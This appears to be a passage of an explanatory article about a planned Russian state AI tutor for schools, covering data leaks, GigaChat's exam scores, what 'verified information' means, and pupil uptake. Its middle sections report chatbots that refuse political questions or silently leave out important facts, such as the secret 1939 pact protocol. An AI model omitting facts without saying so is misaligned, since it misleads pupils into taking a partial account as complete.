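Any large database can also leak. In December 2024 a hacker broke into PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, and claimed to have taken data on about 62 million pupils. Sber admitted in 2019 that an employee had stolen details of customers' credit cards. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. A server's location matters less here than how much data it stores and for how long. The ministry could replace pupils' names with random codes, delete chats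 after 30 days and publish the number of requests it receives from the police.

### How good are Russian models?

GigaChat is good enough for much of the school curriculum, judging by the exams it has taken. In March 2026 professors at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, gave it a master's-level exam in mathematics and computer science. It earned a 4 ("good") and answered 76.9% of 500 computer science questions correctly, according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026). The questions were in the style of MMLU, a test that normally offers four answers per question. If these did too, guessing alone would score 25%, and a candidate who knew about 69% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 76.9%.

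An earlier version of GigaChat scored 67 points on the state school exam in social studies, against an average of 56.4 for candidates in 2023, according to HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat’s Erudition*. That score is respectable but far from the top of the 100-point scale, and the result is old by AI standards.

These exams measure what GigaChat knows, but schools have to choose between it and the alternatives. Comparing it with ChatGPT or DeepSeek requires giving them all the same questions. MERA, a widely used set of tests in Russian, does this for many models, but it is not independent, because Sber's researchers helped create it.

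International comparisons often leave out Russian models. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable American models released in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and no Russian ones. GigaChat and Yandex's models are therefore probably behind the best foreign models overall. The index does not measure how well a model explains a chemistry problem in Russian, and the gap could be small on that task.

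A school tutor also doesn't have to be the strongest model. In the Turkish trial, GPT-4 didn't harm pupils' exam results when it had the correct solutions and gave hints. A slightly weaker Russian model with the textbook's solutions might therefore teach better than a stronger one that gives away the answer. A strong model would still handle unusual mistakes better, such as when a pupil photographs a page of muddled working and asks where the error is.

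Outsiders can check some of this. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of several models, including two from the GigaChat family, under an open-source licence, according to IT Brief UK's *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025). A university can run those models on its own computers and test them without asking Sber. If Sber released the school version the same way, a region could keep pupils' chats on its own servers.

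In a fair comparison, teachers would mark several models' answers to questions from Russian textbooks without knowing which model wrote each answer. Testing each model on a separate set of 2,000 questions would reliably show the difference between one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time, but 500 questions each would not be enough. But only a trial with pupils could show which model helps them learn.

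### What "verified information" could mean

The developers plan to use state textbooks, encyclopedias and material that education specialists have checked, according to Antipov. One common way to do this is to have software search the approved texts for passages that match a pupil's question and give them to the model, which bases its answer on them. This usually reduces mistakes, but the model still writes each answer itself and can misread a correct passage.

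Even a very low error rate would produce many errors across a country. In the British tutoring trial, about one AI message in 700 contained a factual error. If a million Russian pupils each received five messages a day, the same rate would produce about 7,000 messages with errors every day. Kravtsov's promise that the model will contain only reliable information is therefore an aim that no one can guarantee. Antipov notes that the ministry has not explained how the system will catch wrong answers.

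The ministry also intends to control the reliability of answers in history and social studies, where people agree less than in mathematics on what a wrong answer is, and "verified" may simply mean that the state approves. The state history textbook for grade 11, which the former culture minister Vladimir Medinsky co-wrote, presents Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a response to a threat from the West. In March 2022 the United Nations General Assembly deplored the invasion as aggression, by 141 votes to 5. A model that relies on the textbook will probably give pupils the textbook's account and may leave out the General Assembly's.

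Under a Russian AI law that took effect in July 2026, a sovereign model must have at least a billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. It must be under the full control of Russian companies or organisations and comply fully with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to Белкин (2026), in *Суверенную нейросеть для школ планируют представить до конца учебного года*. The definition, as he summarises it, sets no requirement for accuracy.

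In 2025 Sander Noels and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They looked for open refusals and for answers that left out important facts without saying so. They found some of both in all the models, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's own country. A Russian school model would be built for that audience. GigaChat already gives users a stock reply that conversations on certain topics are restricted.

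Leaving out facts is worse for learning than refusing to answer, because a pupil who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. If a grade 10 pupil asks about the Soviet-German pact of 1939 and the reply omits the secret agreement to divide eastern Europe, the answer will look complete unless the pupil already knows about the agreement.

Foreign chatbots are not neutral either. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found in 2023 that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, often refused to answer questions about Putin when they asked in Russian. But pupils can compare answers if they can use several chatbots instead of only one approved source.

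The ministry can fairly reply that every country decides what its schools teach, and that many approve textbooks. Few parents want a chatbot to discuss drugs with a ten-year-old as frankly as with an adult. Foreign companies also choose what to filter, and Russian voters have no say in those choices. A pupil could also lose marks in the state exam because a chatbot contradicted the textbook.

These are good reasons to filter by age and correct errors, but much weaker ones for hiding a disagreement from a 17-year-old, especially as Kravtsov wants AI to develop critical thinking. The model could explain what the textbook says about Crimea, for example, so that the pupil knows what the examiner expects, and then explain why most other governments disagree. When teachers get access, one of the first things they should check is whether the model is allowed to answer like that.

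### Whether pupils would choose it

The school model will have to compete with the foreign chatbots that pupils already use. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital policy, said in June 2026 that the government would not ban foreign AI. Even Life.ru, which receives money from the Ministry of Digital Development, illustrated its article about the Sber agreement with a picture made in ChatGPT.

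Developers want the school model to guide pupils to a solution instead of giving them a finished answer. That is better for learning, but a pupil who wants to finish homework in five minutes will go elsewhere. Antipov jokes in his article that Russian pupils will no longer need a VPN to study but will still find one useful for copying. Estonia's AI tutor had the same problem in its first months.

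The model would therefore be most useful to pupils who already want an explanation. There may be many of them, since Russian pupils most often say they use AI to understand difficult topics or find information. They would no longer need to send their questions to a foreign company or an anonymous Telegram bot. But they may keep using ChatGPT if the school model explains things badly or they suspect that somebody is reading what they write.
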